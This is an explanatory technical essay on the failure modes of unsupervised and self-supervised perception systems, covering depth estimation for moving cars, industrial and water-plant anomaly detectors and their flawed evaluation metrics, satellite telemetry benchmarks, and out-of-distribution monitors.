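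In *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018), Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues describe "holes" of infinite depth in the estimated maps where moving cars should be. Their system, Monodepth2, became the standard baseline for later work.

### Masks, second cameras and separate motion

Researchers mostly report the absolute relative error, the average of |estimated depth − true depth| / true depth. A value of 0.1 means estimates are off by 10 percent on average.

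Monodepth2 addresses this problem with a mask. It drops a pixel from the loss unless the rebuilt frame matches the real one better at that pixel than the unaltered neighbouring frame does. A car that keeps pace with the camera looks the same in both frames, so it no longer affects training. On KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, Monodepth2's error was 0.115 with the mask and 0.120 without it. A second measure, which squares the errors and so gives large ones more weight, was 21 percent higher without the mask. Zhou and colleagues had earlier trained a network to produce a mask, but when Godard and colleagues put a version of it into Monodepth2, the error was 0.123, worse than with no mask.

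The mask handles the fourth row of the table but not the second or fifth. In those two cases, a wrong depth still reconstructs the car better than the unchanged neighbouring frame does, so the car stays in the loss. *R4Dyn* (Gasperini, Koch and colleagues, 2021), a project of the Technical University of Munich and BMW, reports this for oncoming traffic. The mask removed a car in front but kept an oncoming one, and Monodepth2 placed oncoming cars much too near.

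In *Semantically-Guided Representation Learning for Self-Supervised Monocular Depth* (2020), Guizilini, Hou and colleagues used the road surface to check depth estimates. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and the bumper of a car 20 metres away is 1 metre lower than the camera. If the network puts the bumper at 200 metres along the same line of sight, the bumper will be 10 metres below the camera, or 8.5 metres underground. The team trained a network once, discarded every training image in which it placed more than ten pixels well below the road (about 5 percent of KITTI), and trained again from scratch. The infinite depths disappeared in their experiments. An oncoming car would pass this check, because a network that halves the car's distance places it above the road.

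Stereo training avoids the problem because two cameras take their pictures at the same instant, so no car can move between one picture and the other. The known distance between the cameras also fixes the scale. Monodepth2's error on KITTI was 0.115 with video alone, 0.109 with stereo and 0.106 with both. This comparison understates the benefit of stereo, because the video-only model had its scale corrected with lidar and the stereo models did not. Stereo training has other weaknesses, such as points that only one camera can see, and it can't use the huge stock of video from single cameras.

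Another approach estimates each object's motion separately. *Depth Prediction Without the Sensors* (2018) introduced one such system, Struct2Depth. Nguyen and colleagues show that this is hard because, once an object may move by any amount, many combinations of distance and motion explain the same images. For example, a car whose image grows by 0.5 percent could be 20 metres away and advancing 0.9 metres, 40 metres away and advancing 0.8, or 200 metres away and standing still. When Gasperini and colleagues retrained Struct2Depth on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore with much more moving traffic than KITTI, its error on cars was 0.332, compared with 0.198 for Monodepth2.

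*Dynamo-Depth* (2023) reports overall errors more than 57 percent lower than those of earlier methods on nuScenes and 21 percent lower on Waymo Open, another dataset with heavy traffic. Nguyen and colleagues used parked cars to resolve the ambiguity. They trained a network to use the surrounding road to estimate how far away a parked car is, then applied it to moving cars, which look the same as parked cars in a single frame. Their error on moving regions was up to 52.6 percent lower than earlier methods' on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban streets, and up to 14.4 percent lower on KITTI. Klingner, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, had also used stationary cars, but needed a labelled dataset to teach the system what a car looks like.

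### How one misplaced car disappears in the average

The usual KITTI test set has 697 images and caps distances at 80 metres. Suppose that in one image a car 20 metres away accounts for 1 percent of the measured points, and the model places it at 80 metres. The relative error on those points is (80 − 20)/20 = 3. This adds 0.03 to the average for that image but only about 0.00004 to the average for the test set, and papers report only three decimals. Even if one image in 20 contained such a car, Monodepth2's average error would rise only from 0.115 to about 0.117. As with the X-ray classifier's false alarms, somebody has to split the results by group to see the problem.

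The measure also does not distinguish underestimates from overestimates. For a car 20 metres away, estimates of 10 metres and 30 metres both have an error of 0.5, but a system would brake too early if it relied on the 10-metre estimate and might brake too late if it relied on the 30-metre one.

Gurram and López (2023), in *On the Metrics for Evaluating Monocular Depth Estimation*, offer some evidence for the standard measures. They trained object detectors on the output of several depth models and found that the absolute relative error ranked the models much as the detection results did. A developer can therefore use it to choose between models, but a ranking does not show whether the best one is good enough to follow traffic. *Introducing a Class-Aware Metric for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) proposes scoring each class of object separately, with more weight on classes that matter in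 critical driving situations. It also keeps an overall error to cover objects that belong to none of the classes.

### Checking with lidar and radar

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. From a car 20 metres away, that is about 133 nanoseconds, whether or not the car is moving. The measurement does not depend on the static-scene assumption, so it can serve as independent ground truth.

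Gasperini and colleagues used lidar in this way on the nuScenes dataset, where annotators had marked which lidar points belonged to cars, pedestrians and other objects. They compared Monodepth2 with their own system, R4Dyn, which adds radar in training and in operation. Both systems were trained only on data recorded on clear days.

| Absolute relative error | Monodepth2 | R4Dyn with radar |
|---|---|---|
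| Everything, clear day | 0.140 | 0.126 |
| Cars, clear day | 0.198 | 0.125 |
| Vehicles not parked, clear day | 0.230 | 0.159 |
| Cars, rain | 0.261 | 0.171 |
| Cars, night | 0.486 | 0.204 |
| Pedestrians, night | 0.317 | 0.332 |

On a clear day, radar lowered the overall error by 10 percent and the error on cars by 37 percent, so the overall figure greatly understates the improvement on cars. At night, Monodepth2's depth estimates for cars were off by almost half the true distance. Radar more than halved that error but did not help with pedestrians.

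Radar readings need a lot of cleaning before they are useful for training a depth network. They cover only about 0.03 percent of the pixels, and about 35 percent of the readings are affected by echoes that bounce off several surfaces. When Gasperini and colleagues added the raw readings to training, the error on cars rose from 0.186 for their camera-only baseline to 0.484. It fell to 0.134 once they discarded doubtful readings and spread the others over the vehicles they came from. This required a box around each vehicle, from annotators or from a detector trained on labelled images, so the method still depended on some labels.

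A cheap lidar can also help. Bartoccioni and colleagues used a 4-beam model. Some consumer cars already carry this kind, which costs about a hundredth as much as a 64-beam model. They found that it solved the infinite-depth problem partly or completely, depending on its resolution and where it pointed.

R4Dyn used radar to train its depth network and lidar to test it. If it had tested the network against the same radar readings, an echo that misled the network in training could also have made the resulting error look correct in the test.

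### Recent models, night and bad weather

Moving objects remain a major source of error in self-supervised depth estimation, according to *UM-Depth* (2025). Its method detects them by comparing how each pixel moves with how it would move in a static scene, using the estimated depth. This fails when an error in the depth estimate already accounts for the object's motion. For example, a car wrongly placed at 200 metres would match the motion expected of a static object at that distance, so the comparison would miss it.

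Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Robust Driving Perception* that depth estimates for static surfaces settle early in training, while those for moving objects keep changing. Their system, FlexDepth, compares its early and late estimates to find the unstable regions, then retrains and treats those regions separately. On Cityscapes, its error was 0.091 on moving regions and 0.085 on static ones, compared with 0.115 and 0.092 for ProDepth, a 2024 method. The average gap between moving and static regions on this dataset was therefore 0.006 for FlexDepth and 0.023 for ProDepth, but a single car can still be badly misplaced without much effect on the average.

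Large pretrained depth models, often called foundation models, are another possible solution. Zhu and colleagues describe Depth Anything V2, a leading example, as supervised. Unlike the photometric loss, training on distances does not reward placing a car at infinity. On KITTI, Depth Anything V2 had an error of 0.070 without any training on that dataset, while FlexDepth, which had trained on it, had an error of 0.063. The researchers fitted both models' estimates to the true depths before measuring these errors. *Vision-based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Obstacle Avoidance Scenarios* (2025) reports a small road test in which Depth Anything V2 was off by 0.37 metres at a distance of 15 metres, while MiDaS, another model, was off by 5.35 metres. At 3 metres, MiDaS was slightly more accurate.

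Tests of such models do not always include traffic. *MapAnything* (2025) compared several of them for locating objects such as poles and traffic signs, and left out all pixels showing vehicles or people because its reference data no longer contained moving objects. That makes sense for mapping a city, but the results can't show how well the models estimate the distance to a car ahead. *Foundation4D* (2026), which presents a model for autonomous vehicles, reports error by distance, which helps, but it still combines the errors for cars and walls at the same distance.

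Evidence on night and bad weather is more limited. *MetricAnything* (2026) reports that its model stays reliable at night and in rain or fog, but supports this with example images and video. It also notes that rain and fog produce false lidar signals, so the lidar reference can fail in the same conditions as the camera. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), a collection of driving data with measured depths, found that night and bad weather made depth estimates visibly worse and left fewer reference points to check them against. Its main practical advice is to give night and rain images more weight in the last phase of training.

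## Anomaly detectors in a factory and a water treatment plant

Lidar can check a depth network because distance is a definite quantity. An anomaly detector's task is vaguer, because it should raise an alarm when a product is defective or somebody attacks a plant, and nobody can say in advance what the next defect or attack will look like.

Engineers usually train anomaly detectors without labels because they have few examples of the events the detectors are meant to catch. Kauffmann and colleagues, in the same paper that examined the X-ray encoder, note that manufacturing defects are infrequent and vary a lot. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) gives similar reasons for the systems that run pumps, valves and boilers, where labelled attacks are scarce or expensive to obtain and normal operation is repetitive and easy to record. A classifier trained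 on ten known kinds of attack may not recognise an eleventh, but a detector trained on normal operation could in principle catch any departure from it. This works as long as the detector flags harmful events as unusual and does not flag harmless ones, and both conditions can fail.

### From a score to an alarm

The detector scores how unusual each new image or sensor reading is, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Without labelled anomalies, engineers have to set the threshold from normal data. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025), for example, sets it at the 99th percentile of the errors on anomaly-free data from a water plant. About 1 percent of normal readings will therefore exceed the threshold, or 864 a day at one reading a second. That method passes them to a diagnosis algorithm rather than straight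 to an operator. A threshold set this way fixes the false alarm rate as long as the data stay the same, but engineers can't tell from it how many faults the detector will catch.

To measure that, researchers need a labeled test set. Precision, P, is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of real anomalies that the detector catches. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect detector.

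A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how common anomalies are. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of faulty items and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of good ones. If half the items are faulty, 99 percent of its alarms are correct. If one item in a thousand is faulty, only about 8 percent of its alarms are correct. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of anomalies than a factory or plant does, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in use.

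### Product photographs that became too clean

Kauffmann and colleagues tested detectors on MVTec-AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. The training images show only flawless items, and the test images show both flawless and defective ones. The simplest detector, D2Neighbors, compares a new photograph with all the flawless ones, pixel by pixel. Its score is a soft minimum of the squared distances,

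o(x) = −(1/γ) log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²) ],

where x is the new image, the uⱼ are the N training images, and ‖x − uⱼ‖² adds up the squared differences over all 150,528 pixel values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). The exponential shrinks quickly as the distance grows, so the training images most similar to x dominate the score. The constant γ controls how many of them count, and the team set it so that about a quarter effectively did.

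This crude method did surprisingly well on five products: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its F1 score averaged 0.92, and it missed 4 percent of the defects. The researchers limited their analysis to these five.

To find out what produced the scores, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the X-ray heatmaps, and added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back. The conversion represents the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to differences between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). The added step leaves the image and its score unchanged, but lets the method attribute the score to frequencies as well as pixels.

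Much of each score came from the defect, but a noticeable part came from background features that do not usually indicate a defect, such as the edge of the bottle, specks on the pill, stripes in the wood and individual bristles of the toothbrush. The background contributed mostly at high frequencies, while the real defects showed up mainly in the middle frequencies.

Some of the high-frequency detail came from the way the software shrank the photographs. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one original pixel for each new one and discards the rest, which leaves speckle and jagged edges. The team then simulated deployment by switching to resizing with antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother picture. Image quality improved, but the average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

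An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a defect changes 100 pixel values by 1 each, and noise makes any two images differ by 0.05 on each of 100,000 values. The noise adds 100,000 × 0.05² = 250 to the squared distance, and the defect adds 100 × 1² = 100. Flawless items score about 250 and defective ones about 350, so a threshold of 300 separates them. After the switch, the new images are smooth but the stored training images still contain noise. If the noise in different images is unrelated, removing it from one image of a pair halves its contribution, to 125. Flawless items now score about 125 and defective ones about 225, so both fall below the threshold and the defective items raise no alarm.

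The defect in this example is as visible as before. Lowering the threshold to 175 would restore detection, but somebody would first have to notice the problem, and a lack of alarms could also mean that the factory is producing few defects. BIFOLD's account of the study notes that less noise can lead a model to treat every item as normal. An engineer who tracked the average score would see it halve on the day of the software update, but the alarm would not show this because it responds only to high scores. A factory could also send a few items with known defects down the line each shift to check that the detector catches them.

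The exponent in the distance formula matters too. With absolute differences in place of squares, the noise in the example would contribute 5,000 and the defect 100. With fourth powers, the noise would contribute less than 1. In the team's results, F1 likewise fell further with absolute differences (from 0.93 to 0.74) than with fourth powers (from 0.91 to 0.83). The drop with fourth powers is still considerable, so real noise is evidently less mild and uniform than the noise in the example.

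### PatchCore and the repair by blurring

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, compares features instead of pixels. A pretrained network turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, and PatchCore stores lists from images of flawless items. For each patch of a new image, it measures the distance to the closest stored list. The image's score is the largest of these distances, so one odd patch is enough to raise an alarm: o(x) = maxₖ minⱼ ‖φₖ(x) − uⱼ‖, where φₖ(x) is the list for patch k and the uⱼ are the stored lists. PatchCore's F1 fell less than that of D2Neighbors, but it still dropped from 0.92 to 0.85.

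| F1 score | D2Neighbors, original | D2Neighbors, smoother images | PatchCore, original | PatchCore, smoother images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Toothbrushes account for about three quarters of PatchCore's total loss. The researchers suspect that smoothing weakened the thin bent bristles that make a toothbrush defective, so the network no longer detected them. D2Neighbors had its largest loss on wood, where the original images were noisy throughout. Neither detector lost much on pills, so a factory that tested the new routine only on pills would have found little wrong.

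The team fixed this by blurring every image with a filter 11 pixels wide before it reached the detector, during both training and use. The blur removed the fine detail that the two resizing routines handled differently. D2Neighbors then had an F1 of 0.94 on the original images and 0.93 on the smoother ones, and PatchCore had 0.97 and 0.96. Even on toothbrushes, whose thin bristles a blur would be expected to hide, PatchCore reached 0.98 with the smoother images. The team's only explanation is a hypothesis that blurred images pass through the pretrained network better.

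Blurring suits these five products because their defects are mostly not in the finest detail. If a camera lens maker used it when checking for hairline scratches, it might remove the scratches along with the noise, and only a test on labelled images would show this. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the detectors' weakness partly to the lack of labels. Networks trained to tell classes apart learn to filter out frequencies that do not help, whereas a detector that measures distance to normal images has no information about which differences matter.

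The experiment did not involve a factory, but *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, describes its test conditions as "plausible dataset shifts". That seems fair, since an ordinary software change could introduce the smoother routine, which is the default in a common image-processing library.

### A small water plant that researchers attack

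Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a working, scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers attack on purpose. It produces about five gallons (19 litres) of clean water a minute. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes its six stages: the plant takes in raw water, doses it with chemicals, filters it through fine membranes, removes chlorine, pushes it through reverse osmosis units, and finally distributes it and flushes the filters. Small industrial computers read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves.

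The plant's best-known dataset dates from 2015. It covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports 41 attacks. Some made stealthy changes to one stage, and others manipulated pumps or valves aggressively. An attacker who falsifies a tank's water level reading can make the controller keep pumping until the tank overflows. *SRLR* (2025) reports 495,000 readings for training and 449,919 for testing, from 51 sensors and actuators. At one reading a second, these cover 11 days. About 12 percent of the test readings fall within an attack.

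A typical detector learns from days of normal operation to predict the next sensor readings from the preceding ones. Its anomaly score is the difference between the predicted and actual readings. If a pump is filling a tank, the level should rise, so a level that stays flat produces a high score. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* lists many variants, including recurrent and convolutional networks and much simpler statistical methods. None of them needs labels during training, but they all need recordings without attacks, so someone has to confirm that the recordings contain none. A detector that uses only sensor readings can miss an attack that shows up only in the network traffic.

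SWaT is still in use more than a decade later. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) uses it alongside WADI, a water distribution testbed with 127 channels, and HAI, which combines power generation and water treatment. The paper describes unsupervised deep networks as the standard baseline on all three.

### How random alarms came to score 0.98

For years, researchers scored such detectors with a procedure called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment within an attack, the procedure counts the whole attack as detected before computing F1. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the reasoning, which is that one correct alarm is enough for an operator to look at the data and find the rest of the attack. This reasoning is sensible, but the procedure gives long attacks enormous weight.

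Point adjustment can give even random guessing a high score on SWaT, because it counts every second of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The attacked readings cover about 54,600 seconds, an average of 22 minutes for each of the 41 attacks. A detector that ignores the plant and flags 0.4 percent of seconds at random has a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.996¹³³²) of flagging at least one second of a 22-minute attack. Point adjustment then credits it with about 54,400 correct seconds. It also flags about 1,580 seconds in the normal periods, so its adjusted precision is 97 percent and its F1 is 0.98. Without the adjustment, its precision is 12 percent, its recall is 0.4 percent and its F1 is 0.008. The real attacks vary in length, so the exact numbers would differ. On a normal day, this detector would raise about 350 false alarms.

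In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) credits Kim and colleagues with showing in 2022 that random scores could match the best published methods under point adjustment. Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained network did about as well as existing detectors even without the adjustment. Lyu reproduced the point-adjustment result on synthetic data, where random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.89.

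The simplest remedy is to compute precision before the adjustment and recall after it, which *Navigating the Metric Maze* considers closer to the original reasoning. The random SWaT detector would then have an F1 of about 0.22. Kim and colleagues proposed crediting a detector with a whole attack only if it flags at least a set percentage of it. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each attack as one event. A detector that finds one long anomaly and raises two false alarms can have an adjusted precision of 0.8, but its precision by event is one in three. *TimeSeriesBench* also considers requiring an alarm within the first k moments, since an alarm is of little use to an operator after the tank has overflowed.

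### Test data with easy answers

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh examined popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and others, though not SWaT, and found that many of the anomalies could be detected with a single line of standard code. One such line flags every moment at which the value jumps by more than a fixed amount. With a few variants of this, they solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86 percent). They chose the threshold and other constants separately for each series by trying values until one worked, so the code is not a usable detector, but it does show that success on these series is weak evidence for a complicated detector.

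They describe three further flaws. Some datasets contain far too many anomalies, and in a few of them, one long anomaly makes up more than half of the test data. SWaT's anomaly rate of 12 percent is also much higher than a real plant would expect. Some labels are wrong, for example where one part of a constant line is labelled anomalous and the next part is not. Some recordings run until the machine fails, so a detector can score well by favouring the end of the recording.

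Wu and Keogh also give an example of why counting detected anomalies isn't enough. A weakening pump spoils a batch every night for ten nights. One detector finds only the first anomaly, which saves ten batches, and another finds only the last, which saves one, but both have found one anomaly in ten. Their own replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has exactly one anomaly in each of its 250 series, and the detector only has to pick the most likely location. This makes scores easy to understand but, as they acknowledge, means that false alarms have to be tested separately. A plant operator would want that separate test most of all, because the operator doesn't know in advance how many attacks the day's data contain.

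### What the newer measures reward

Point adjustment is no longer well regarded, but *SRLR* still reports adjusted scores beside plain ones. Lyu's preprint tests the measures that replaced it by using them to score random or otherwise useless detectors. It counts how often a useless detector gets at least 90 percent of the score of the best of six real ones. No newer measure fails badly when the useless detectors are run only once. The measures differ when someone runs those detectors many times and reports only the best result, a practice Lyu considers common in machine learning.

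| Measure | Best of 1 try | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The percentages are the share of the archive's 250 series on which useless detectors came close to a real one. Affiliation-F1 gives credit for alarms near an anomaly in time, so much credit that one random run typically scores 0.68. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR both average over many thresholds and allow for near misses. VUS-ROC is based on how often the scores rank an anomalous moment above a normal one. A random ranking does so about half the time, but with one short anomaly the result varies widely between runs, and the best of many can look excellent. VUS-PR is based on precision, which for random alarms is about equal to the share of moments that are anomalous, typically 0.34 percent in this archive. Taking the best of many random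 runs does little to raise it.

That protection may be weaker on SWaT, which Lyu did not test. It depends on anomalies being rare, and the one exception Lyu found was on a collection where they are more common than in the UCR archive. Anomalies are even more common in SWaT, at 12 percent.

Another approach is to correct scores for chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows the formula (V − E)/(M − E) from research on clustering, where V is the detector's score, E is the expected score of a random detector and M is the maximum score. If random detectors average 0.68 and the maximum is 1, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

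Better measures have not yet shown which detection methods perform best. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes this uncertainty largely to flawed evaluation. The usual protocol in this field also tries many thresholds and reports the one with the highest F1 score. Finding that threshold requires knowing where the attacks were, but a plant has to choose its threshold before any attacks occur.

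### Spacecraft and harmless rare events

The European Space Agency (ESA) has built a benchmark closer to what operators face. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) uses real telemetry from two missions, with more than 700 million data points each. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning experts marked 844 events, of which about 150 were anomalies. Nearly all the others were "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations, which look unusual but are harmless.

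On the smaller set of channels from the first mission, a detector could find most events and still raise many false alarms.

| Detector | Precision, by event | Recall, by event |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Below 0.001 | 0.754 |
| Isolation forest, windowed | Below 0.001 | 0.738 |
| Telemanom-ESA | 0.148 | 0.894 |
| Telemanom-ESA, pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 |

Nearest neighbours, a relative of D2Neighbors, found three quarters of the events, but fewer than about one in a thousand of its detections were correct. Noise and irregular sampling caused most of the false detections. Telemanom learns by forecasting the next values, which makes it self-supervised in the sense used here. It also merges neighbouring detections into one. A pruning step removed almost all its false alarms, but also more than half of the events it had found. Kotowski and colleagues mostly kept default settings, so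 tuning could improve all these figures. They also anonymised the data, which rules out methods that use knowledge of the spacecraft's physics.

On the second mission, the windowed isolation forest did very well on the smaller set of channels, with a combined score of 0.949, but most of the events there were harmless and involved sudden, obvious changes. In the full set of channels, no detector accurately identified the nine real anomalies among the many planned events. A reset is a nominal event if an operator commanded it and an anomaly otherwise. The telemetry may look identical either way, so a detector needs the command log to tell them apart, and none of the tested algorithms could explicitly separate nominal events from anomalies. This limit comes from the training objective as much as from the algorithms, because a detector that learns what is normal can measure how rare an event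 is, but an operator needs to know whether something is wrong.

### Eighty-six false alarms a day

Suppose a plant has one real event a month, and its detector always catches it with one alarm. The detector produces one score a second and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the detector raises about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes.

| False alarm rate per score | False alarms a day | False alarms in 30 days | Chance that a given alarm is real |
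|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 864 | 25,920 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 2,592 | 0.04% |
| 0.01% | 8.6 | 259 | 0.4% |
| 0.0001% | 0.09 | 2.6 | 28% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, if each check takes five minutes, operators spend more than seven hours a day on false alarms. An operator who dismissed all 2,593 alarms without checking would be right 2,592 times and miss the one attack. This holds even if the operator stays fully alert and keeps trusting the detector. The same arithmetic applies if the detector monitors another learned model, such as a car's camera system, and each alarm makes the car slow down.

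False alarms tend to come in bursts, because whatever makes one reading unusual often lasts into the next. Merging neighbouring alarms might turn 86 a day into ten or so. Raising the threshold, or waiting until the score has stayed high for a minute, reduces the number further. But a higher threshold misses faint attacks, and waiting delays every alarm. Combining the detector with records the operators already keep could help without these drawbacks. If the plant logs maintenance and planned flushing, software can label alarms that coincide with them, though an attacker who knows the schedule could exploit this.

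To raise no more than one false alarm a month, a detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2.6 million scores or lower. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about three months of operation without a false alarm. SWaT's test data contain only about 4.6 days of normal operation, so a detector could raise no false alarms on them and still average 20 a month in use. A plant can gather the missing evidence by running the detector silently beside its existing alarms for a few months.

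## Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs, and the fallback they trigger

An operator in a water plant may have five minutes to check an alarm, but a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second. Engineers have therefore proposed connecting a vehicle's alarm to its controls. A second model, trained without labels on ordinary driving, receives the same camera images as the driving network. When an image is too unlike the training data, the system hands control to a fallback, such as slowing down and stopping.

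Researchers call recognizing unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection. It is attractive because a driving network outputs a steering angle for any image, and the angle doesn't show whether the image resembled the training data. The monitor also needs no examples of crashes, but it must give dangerous images unusual scores, and a well-known experiment showed that it can fail badly at this.

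### House numbers that scored as more normal than the training photographs

Such a monitor can use a generative model, which learns how the training images are distributed. The model gives every possible image x a likelihood p(x), and training raises the average log p(x) over the training images. Because p(x) must add up to 1 over all possible images, raising it for some images lowers it for others. Images unlike the training data should therefore get a low likelihood, and the monitor could flag any image whose likelihood is below a threshold.

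In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea, which they trace to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and had it score photographs of house numbers. They trained another Glow model on pictures of clothing and had it score handwritten digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension (−log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values), so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

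| Training images | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images got the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigned a typical house number a likelihood more than 10⁹⁹⁰ times that of a typical photograph. Scores were higher throughout the range of house-number images, so a few odd images did not cause the gap.

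Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single colour scored best, at 0.589 bits. Mud covering a car's camera lens would produce a nearly uniform image, and a monitor of this kind might rate that image as more normal than any clear view of the road.

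Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause in Glow's formula,

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

Here f is a network that turns the image into another list of numbers, q is a simple bell-curve density for those numbers, and the second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first term, as hoped, but much higher on the second. They still scored higher overall when the team built a version of Glow in which the correction is the same for every image, so the correction can't be the only cause.

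The proposed explanation is that pixel values in the two collections have roughly the same mean but vary less among the house numbers. Suppose the training images were lists of 3,072 independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. For a typical training image, that sum is about 3,072. For an image from a collection with half the variance, it is about 1,536, so its log-likelihood is 768 higher. An image of all zeros scores highest because the density peaks there, but the region around that peak is so small that almost all training images lie far from it.

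For the simplified version of Glow, the team estimated the gap in log-likelihood between house numbers and photographs as

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ²,

where 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance in the three colour channels, the α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the bell curve. Squares cannot be negative, so the estimate favours the house numbers whatever the weights are, and further training would not reverse it. The approximation is crude, as the team admits, but it led to a prediction that they could check. Making photographs greyer, which reduces their variance, did raise their likelihood. The factory detector that missed defects in smoother photographs had a similar weakness.

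A monitor could also flag images whose likelihood is suspiciously high. That should catch the house numbers and the muddy lens, but not an unfamiliar image that varies about as much as the training photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that the models capture low-level statistics rather than what the pictures show. They also mention a fix by other researchers, who included outliers in training. Whoever chooses those outliers has to guess what the system will encounter.

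### When an algorithm can learn to detect the unfamiliar

Better models might avoid this particular failure, but some limits apply to every algorithm. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out such limits, extending *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

In their framework, familiar inputs come from one distribution and unfamiliar inputs from another, and the algorithm trains only on labeled familiar inputs. Detection is learnable for a given collection of such distribution pairs if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every pair in the collection as its training data grow. The problem is difficult because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs.

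If the collection includes every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, detection is not learnable, because some pairs overlap. Suppose a blurred night image could come from either distribution. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and a rule that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, but no rule can avoid both kinds of error on the blurred image. The best compromise depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, which can't be learned from the training data.

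Detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that this happens if three conditions hold: the available rules have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), for any input at least one rule would flag it, and there is no cap on how many inputs a rule may accept. Standard neural networks usually have limited complexity in this sense. Roughly speaking, a finite training set leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them.

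For ordinary fully connected networks, the team shows that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel value is one of 256 levels, but a 32-by-32 colour image can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

Their more useful positive result applies when a developer has a finite number of possible training distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if a single rule can come close to the lowest error both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. The researchers expect this condition to hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

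Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish between an algorithm that will succeed after a known number of examples and one that will succeed eventually, without a number known in advance. Their results depend on the assumptions made about the two distributions.

| Assumption | Succeeds eventually? | Number of examples known in advance? |
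|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) and has a density | Yes | No |

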